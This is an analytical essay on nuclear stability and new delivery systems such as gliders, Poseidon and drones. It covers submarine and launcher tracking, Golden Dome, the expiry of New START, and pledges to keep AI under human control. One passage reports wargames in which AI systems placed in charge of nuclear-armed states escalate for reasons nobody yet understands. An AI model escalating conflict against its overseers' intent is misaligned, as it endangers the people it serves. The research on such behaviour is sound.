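To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must find it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves. If a missile arrives 15 minutes after the launcher is located, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of that position, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A conventional warhead would need to land within a few dozen metres of the launcher. A glider could correct its course on the way, which an ordinary ballistic warhead can't do, but only if sensors kept tracking the launcher and updates could be sent to the glider in flight.

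Satellites may eventually be able to follow launchers continuously. When Chyba wrote in 2020, Planet Labs was already photographing the Earth's whole land surface every day, and another company was planning hourly radar images. Continuous tracking would take far more satellites, and AI to pick the launchers out of the images almost at once. The defender could respond with tunnels, decoys and jamming, but the other side might mistake an attack on its satellites for the start of a nuclear war.

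Missile submarines are harder still to find. A drone that can detect a submarine at a distance r while moving at speed v searches, in a time t, an area of

A = 2rvt

A drone that could detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away and searched at 5 knots would cover about 2,200 square kilometres a day. A navy would need about 4,500 of these drones to search 10 million square kilometres of the Pacific once a day, and a submarine could still pass between them undetected. Horowitz adds that small drones have little power, and that a drone would have difficulty transmitting its findings from under water.

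Narrow passages take fewer sensors to monitor than open ocean. The waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, through which Russian submarines reach the open Atlantic, are about 1,100 kilometres wide. With the same detection range, a single line of 110 sensors could cover them. Russian and Chinese submarines have to use such passages to reach the open ocean, so drones and seabed sensors threaten them more than they threaten American ones. Both countries can avoid the passages by keeping their submarines close to home, and longer-range missiles make this easier. The Pentagon thinks China has now replaced all its older submarine missiles with the longer-range JL-3.

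An attacker would also need to find almost every submarine. With a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, independently of the others, it would have a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten (0.9¹⁰). A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more vulnerable.

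AI matters more here than in the argument about missile defence, though it would be used mostly to search for targets and much less in the gliders. It can also help the side trying to hide its forces. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that emerging technologies may offer new ways to deceive an enemy and more robust warning and communications. Krause and colleagues write that Russia may use autonomous weapons to guard its silos.

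A government may act on its fears about a rival's technology before that technology works. Rivals can observe a missile test, but they may not detect an advance in software until someone uses it. Chyba expects states to assume the worst about progress they cannot see. He thinks even an imperfect system for tracking mobile missiles would probably be destabilising, because the country being tracked might decide it had to keep its missiles ready to launch on warning.

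### Accidents with nobody on board

Uncrewed craft can collide with ships, drift into foreign waters, break down or keep following an order that no longer makes sense. An opponent may mistake any of these for a deliberate act.

The record of drone incidents so far is fairly reassuring. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the likely deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, which then crashed. None of these incidents led to war, and the lack of a crew probably helped.

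The same lack of a crew could make incidents more frequent. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) describes a survey experiment in which researchers asked experts and members of the public about sending an aircraft into a contested area. They wanted to know whether countries would be more willing to risk a drone than a crewed aircraft, more willing to shoot one down, and likely to escalate afterwards. Many small incidents with little escalation from each are not obviously safer than a few serious ones.

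None of the three lost drones carried a nuclear weapon. Russia would have much stronger reasons to recover a lost Poseidon, and a rival would have much stronger reasons to seize it. If the vehicle sank, its reactor and perhaps a warhead would lie on the seabed. Crewed submarines can collide too, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in February 2009. Poseidon's reactor and warhead would add more to the danger of an accident than any AI on board.

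Autonomy also makes a drone's movements harder to interpret. A Chinese survey drone that happened to follow the same course as an American missile submarine might appear to be hunting it. The submarine's captain would have no drone crew to contact, and Chinese commanders might not know where the drone was.

Horowitz doubts that many countries will put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, because leaders want firm control of them. General Robin Rand, who then ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the B-21 bomber, particularly for its nuclear mission. Horowitz concedes that Russia is a large exception. He argues that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more risks it will take with automation. If he is right, American efforts to threaten Russian and Chinese retaliatory forces could encourage both countries to build the uncrewed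 nuclear weapons that Americans find most alarming.

### Experiments on automation and escalation

There is little direct evidence of how people behave when autonomous weapons enter a crisis. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran an exploratory wargame in which players controlled both crewed and autonomous forces in a conventional conflict. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than autonomous ones, presumably because an attacker who kills soldiers has to expect a stronger reaction. A wargame can reveal possible causes of escalation but can't show how often they would lead to it.

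In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) used survey experiments to study a threat to automate the launch decision itself. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version of the threat, while members of parliament read both.

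The table shows the effect of automation, compared with an equally explicit threat that left the decision to a human.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
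| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Automation made the threat more frightening to the public, but its effect on politicians was smaller and less consistent. The members of parliament thought a nuclear strike was about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with a machine, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent when the threat was explicit.

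These results concern launch decisions, so they have little bearing on a neural network that steers a glider, but they are more relevant to Poseidon. If Russia announced that a Poseidon at sea would attack unless ordered to stop, it would be making a threat much like Putin's in the experiment. But the participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. In reality, a rival would find it very hard to confirm what a torpedo's software would do, which should make the threat less convincing.

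Some newer wargames use AI systems as the players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they acknowledge in their subtitle that nobody yet knows why such systems escalate. This work is relevant to governments that take advice from AI, but much less so to gliders or drones. Evidence on how soldiers treat advice from a machine is also scarce, and Resnick Samotin (2026) sought to add to it with a survey experiment on 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

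### Golden Dome and the next round

A weapon that secures one country's ability to retaliate may lead its rival to build new defences, which then give the first country a reason to build more weapons. The United States has responded with Golden Dome, a missile defence system for the whole country. Trump ordered work on it in January 2025, naming hypersonic missiles among the threats, and presented his plans that May. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the system is meant to stop attacks by rogue states and decapitation strikes, which aim to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement.

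The most contentious part of Golden Dome would be in space. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their rockets were still burning. The system could need thousands of interceptors in orbit, none of which yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

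A rough calculation shows why it takes so many. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If an interceptor can reach a missile within a distance d, the number needed to keep one in range of every point on Earth is at least

n = 4πR² / πd² = 4R²/d²

where R is the Earth's radius. A solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second for 150 seconds of that time can reach 600 kilometres, which gives n ≈ 450. To stop ten missiles launched together from one area, the United States would need about 4,500. Russia or China could answer by adding ten more missiles in the same place, or by building rockets that burn out sooner. If a shorter burn halved the distance an interceptor could cover, the number needed would be four times as large. The attacker's countermeasures look much cheaper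 than the defence, which is a recipe for an arms race.

Space-based interceptors would also take away much of Avangard's advantage. They would strike during the boost phase, when a glider is still attached to its rocket and can't manoeuvre. They would not affect Poseidon. If Golden Dome worked, Russia would therefore have more reason to invest in underwater weapons and cruise missiles.

By this calculation, the American defence would have about 30 seconds to detect a launch, identify it and decide to fire. People could set the rules in advance, but software would have to make most of that decision. An error might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew into orbit. China's 2021 test reportedly used a rocket that normally launches satellites, so it would be hard to tell a weapon launch from a space launch in that time. In this case the American defence, rather than the weapons it was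 meant to stop, would create the pressure for autonomy.

Golden Dome is still at an early stage. Its first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money from the 2026 budget, although Congress had passed only a stopgap budget (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

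A day after Putin announced the Poseidon test in October 2025, Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The order still shows how a test of one delivery system can set off a wider dispute about nuclear weapons.

These reactions weaken the claim that the new weapons stabilise deterrence, but they don't refute it. Russia and China would probably have kept building without Golden Dome, and the United States had been working on missile defence for decades before Avangard entered service. An arms race can also make a crisis less dangerous. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a larger and more capable arsenal could leave China's leaders less worried about losing it, and so less likely to overreact. That benefit would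 be lost if the United States built enough new defences and strike weapons to make them worry again.

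## Arms control and pledges of human control

No treaty now limits how many of these weapons Russia or China can build. China never accepted such limits, and New START, Russia's 2010 treaty with the United States, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Governments have promised to keep AI under human control, but these promises are short, non-binding and vague about what a weapon may do after launch.

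### Which weapons New START covered

New START defined an intercontinental ballistic missile as a missile that had a range of more than 5,500 kilometres and followed a ballistic path for most of its flight. It defined a heavy bomber as a bomber that had a range of more than 8,000 kilometres or carried nuclear cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres.

| Weapon | Under New START | Reason |
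|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Counted | Its rocket, the SS-19, was already on the treaty's list |
| Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-160M | Counted as one warhead each | Long range |
| PAK DA | Would have counted once built | Long range |
| Tu-22M3 and Tu-22M3M | Not counted | Shorter range; not declared as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
| Okhotnik | Not counted | Range too short |
| Poseidon | Not counted | Neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber |
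| All Chinese weapons | Not counted | China was not a party |

Russia accepted that Avangard counted under New START and showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. But the treaty covered Avangard only because it was mounted on an old Soviet rocket. Because a glider does not follow a ballistic path for most of a long flight, Russia could have argued that one on a purpose-built rocket was exempt. The United States had helped create this gap. It was developing conventional gliders when it negotiated the treaty, and it told Russia, which disagreed, that it did not consider such weapons covered.

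The Tu-22M3M arguably met the second definition if Russia has a nuclear version of the Kh-32 missile, which reportedly flies up to 1,000 kilometres. The treaty undercounted the warheads for the bombers it covered. A Tu-160 can carry 12 nuclear cruise missiles but counted as one warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues note that warheads stored at bomber bases did not count as deployed.

Either side could ask a joint commission to consider a "new kind" of strategic weapon such as Poseidon, but the other did not have to accept limits on it.

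Two older treaties might apply to some of these weapons. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which Russia and China have both joined, bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of 12 nautical miles. Skif, the reported version of Poseidon that would launch from the seabed, seems to fall under this ban. Russia could argue that a vehicle able to leave the seabed is only a vessel resting there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States said that year that the Soviet fractional orbital weapon did not violate the treaty, because the weapon would come down before completing an orbit. China could make the same argument about an armed orbital glider.

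### What the expiry ended

Much of New START had stopped working before it expired. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the US State Department could not confirm that Russia had kept to the limit throughout 2024, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limit by a large amount, but thought a small excess was possible.

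The expiry removed the limit, so Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues think a full reload would take months for the submarines and several years for the land-based missiles, so most of the increase would be slow. The expiry also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. That promise also helped with payload ambiguity, because the same satellites watch launchers and warhead stores.

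In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired. After it expired, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now and reconsider in 2027.

The offer did not restore inspections, so the United States would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check Russian compliance. Accepting would still have had little downside, because neither side could add many warheads in a year except on bombers and submarines. The stronger American objection is that the treaty did not cover China or the roughly 1,800 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues estimate Russia has for shorter-range weapons.

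Talks since then have produced few public results. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises met in Casablanca in the spring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, but diplomats did not expect a joint statement from them at the treaty's review conference. Yeaw spoke at the conference on 29 April about an American proposal to the five. Diplomats could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The evidence that Trump raised arms control in Beijing is mainly his own account.

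### Promises about human control

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to sign a broader pledge by about 60 countries to maintain human control over "all actions" critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*). That pledge is not legally binding (AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

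The word "executing" could extend the Seoul pledge to what a weapon does after launch. The United States, Britain and France had already adopted the same wording in 2022. China's preference for the narrower text could mean that it wants freedom to automate other parts of its nuclear forces, or only that it distrusts wording drafted in Washington.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of "relevant weapon systems", which could include conventional gliders and underwater drones as well as nuclear missiles. The paper does not define "relevant", so China can decide later which weapons the phrase covers.

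Russia has no known agreement of this kind with the United States. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited Russia and China to promise that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Russia's launch procedure appears to require human approval. Kristensen and colleagues write that either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must co-sign an order from Putin. Even Perimetr, the Soviet back-up system, left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

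Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase is much broader than the second. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither weapons nor an agreement on military decisions. Bessent may have described the talks accurately, but China has not publicly committed itself to his version.

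### A test case for the pledges

Suppose Putin orders the launch of a Poseidon at an American port, and its software then chooses the route for three days. The table shows how each promise would apply if Russia had made it. In the last column, the software also switches to a different target on the way.

| Promise | Software chooses the route | Software changes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024: the decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Unclear |
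| Seoul, 2024: all actions critical to informing and executing that decision | Perhaps forbidden | Forbidden |
| China's white paper, 2025: "relevant weapon systems" | Depends on "relevant" and "control" | Probably forbidden, if Poseidon is "relevant" |
| Bessent's account, 2026: "major military actions" | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |

The Biden–Xi wording does not cover Poseidon's voyage, because by then a person has already decided to use the weapon. A pledge to ban all self-steering after launch would also ban missiles that every nuclear power already has. A more useful pledge would require a human to set the target before launch, and would require any weapon that travels for days to stop unless it receives an order to continue.

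Russia would object to the second condition, because an enemy could then stop Poseidon by destroying Russia's transmitters. To verify either condition, inspectors would have to examine the software, which Russia would never allow, and technicians could replace it after the inspectors left.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report that Saalman co-wrote, finds that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. They do not even share a meaning for "nuclear command, control and communications". In China it refers mainly to software for command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear powers start by telling one another which specific features of AI they consider destabilising.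 This modest step is sensible because governments could take it without inspections or an agreed definition of AI.

At a summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these have no enforcement or verification, and compares them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. The channel could help if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. American and Chinese security experts warned that such interference could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

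### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to draft rules on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether the rules will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so American and Russian opposition prevented its 128 parties from starting treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

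Even binding rules might not cover most of the weapons in this field. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so nuclear powers would probably resist any text that applied to their nuclear forces. UN guidance also defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Avangard does not meet that definition if people choose its target before launch, however advanced its autopilot. A Poseidon aimed at a port and a GJ-11 drone controlled by its operators would not meet it either, but a Poseidon that searched for warships would.

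CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes China's position as strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that combine several features, including full autonomy, no way to terminate the attack and the ability to evolve by learning. Few real weapons would have all of these features. Poseidon, for example, might be impossible to stop, but nothing suggests that it learns during its voyage.

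### No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms

In a 2020 article for the East-West Center, Saalman called for reviving arms control because AI-controlled uncrewed platforms could increase the risk of nuclear escalation. The most direct answer would be a ban on arming such platforms with nuclear weapons, but it would have to exempt missiles, which are also uncrewed. A workable rule might cover any uncrewed vehicle that can return to base, or that can travel for more than a few hours carrying a nuclear weapon. The time limit would cover Poseidon but not cruise missiles that fly for three or four hours.

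Russia would object most to a ban on nuclear-armed drones, because it has spent decades developing Poseidon. China would give up little if, as the evidence suggests, none of its drones has a nuclear role, but it would probably refuse the inspections. The United States might not want to rule out an uncrewed version of a future bomber. The states most likely to sign are therefore those with the least to give up. A ban that exempted Poseidon but stopped other states from copying it would still have some value, especially if Russia also agreed to limit the number of submarines that carry it.

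Those submarines are easy to count from space. Checking a drone's payload is harder, since an aircraft or an underwater vehicle can hide a nuclear warhead. New START offers a precedent for checking at close range. It let inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, because plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through a missile's casing. But heavy shielding can block the neutrons, and a warhead made with uranium gives off far fewer. An inspection also shows only what the vehicle is carrying that day.

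### Notice of launches

Under a 1988 agreement, Russia and the United States give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. China has a notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it warned the United States before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. An agreement that also covered gliders, shorter-range missiles and space launches would have applied to China's undisclosed orbital test in 2021.

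Satellites can detect an unannounced rocket launch, so this proposal is the easiest to verify, at least for rockets. They cannot check a claim that a rocket carries a spacecraft or a conventional warhead. Underwater tests would be harder to monitor because they produce no flame. More importantly, advance notice mainly makes peacetime tests safer, because a government planning a surprise attack would either not announce it or announce a false test.

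China has long argued that openness favours the stronger nuclear power, and it suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Tong Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception between the two countries increasingly shape their nuclear relationship. If so, even notifying each other of tests could help, because each side would have fewer surprises to explain.

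### Separate bases

China could reduce confusion over which DF-26 missiles are nuclear by assigning the nuclear and conventional ones to different brigades, as it mostly did with the DF-21. The brigades' bases would have to be far enough apart that their launchers could not mix in the field. Satellite images could confirm where the brigades were based, but not which warheads their missiles carried.

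Inspectors could do better. Suppose China declared a base with 24 launchers conventional but secretly gave six of them nuclear missiles. The chance that inspectors would find at least one by checking five launchers at random is

1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 80%

A few inspections would therefore seriously deter cheating, if crews could not swap warheads before the inspectors arrived. China has never let foreign inspectors near its nuclear missiles.

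Separating nuclear from conventional forces would also remove whatever protection ambiguity gives China's conventional missiles. Russia would object more strongly because, according to Kristensen and colleagues, nearly all its shorter-range nuclear weapons use launchers that also fire conventional weapons. The United States would find it awkward to demand that others separate their forces, since it relies on dual-capable aircraft itself.

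### Rules for incidents with drones

Karlik argues in *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War* that uncrewed craft are tempting targets because attacking them seems less provocative than attacking a crew. The rules that navies already use were written for craft with someone on board to answer a signal. The United States agreed on such rules for ships and aircraft with the Soviet Union in 1972 and with China in 2014.

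New rules could require a drone that loses contact to surface or fly home, set a deadline for returning captured drones, and keep underwater drones away from missile submarines. Governments could easily see whether a captured drone came back on time. They could not check whether drones stayed away from their submarines without revealing where the submarines were, and a drone that broadcast its presence underwater would be useless for spying. Chinese officers, who want American surveillance near China's coast to stop, have long complained that safety rules make it easier.

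An agreement to talk after an incident is more likely. In September 2026 the American and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that China's statement gave few details (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

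A 1971 agreement requires Moscow and Washington to notify each other at once of an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. It would presumably cover an armed Poseidon torpedo that went astray, but Russia can report the loss only if it knows the torpedo is missing.
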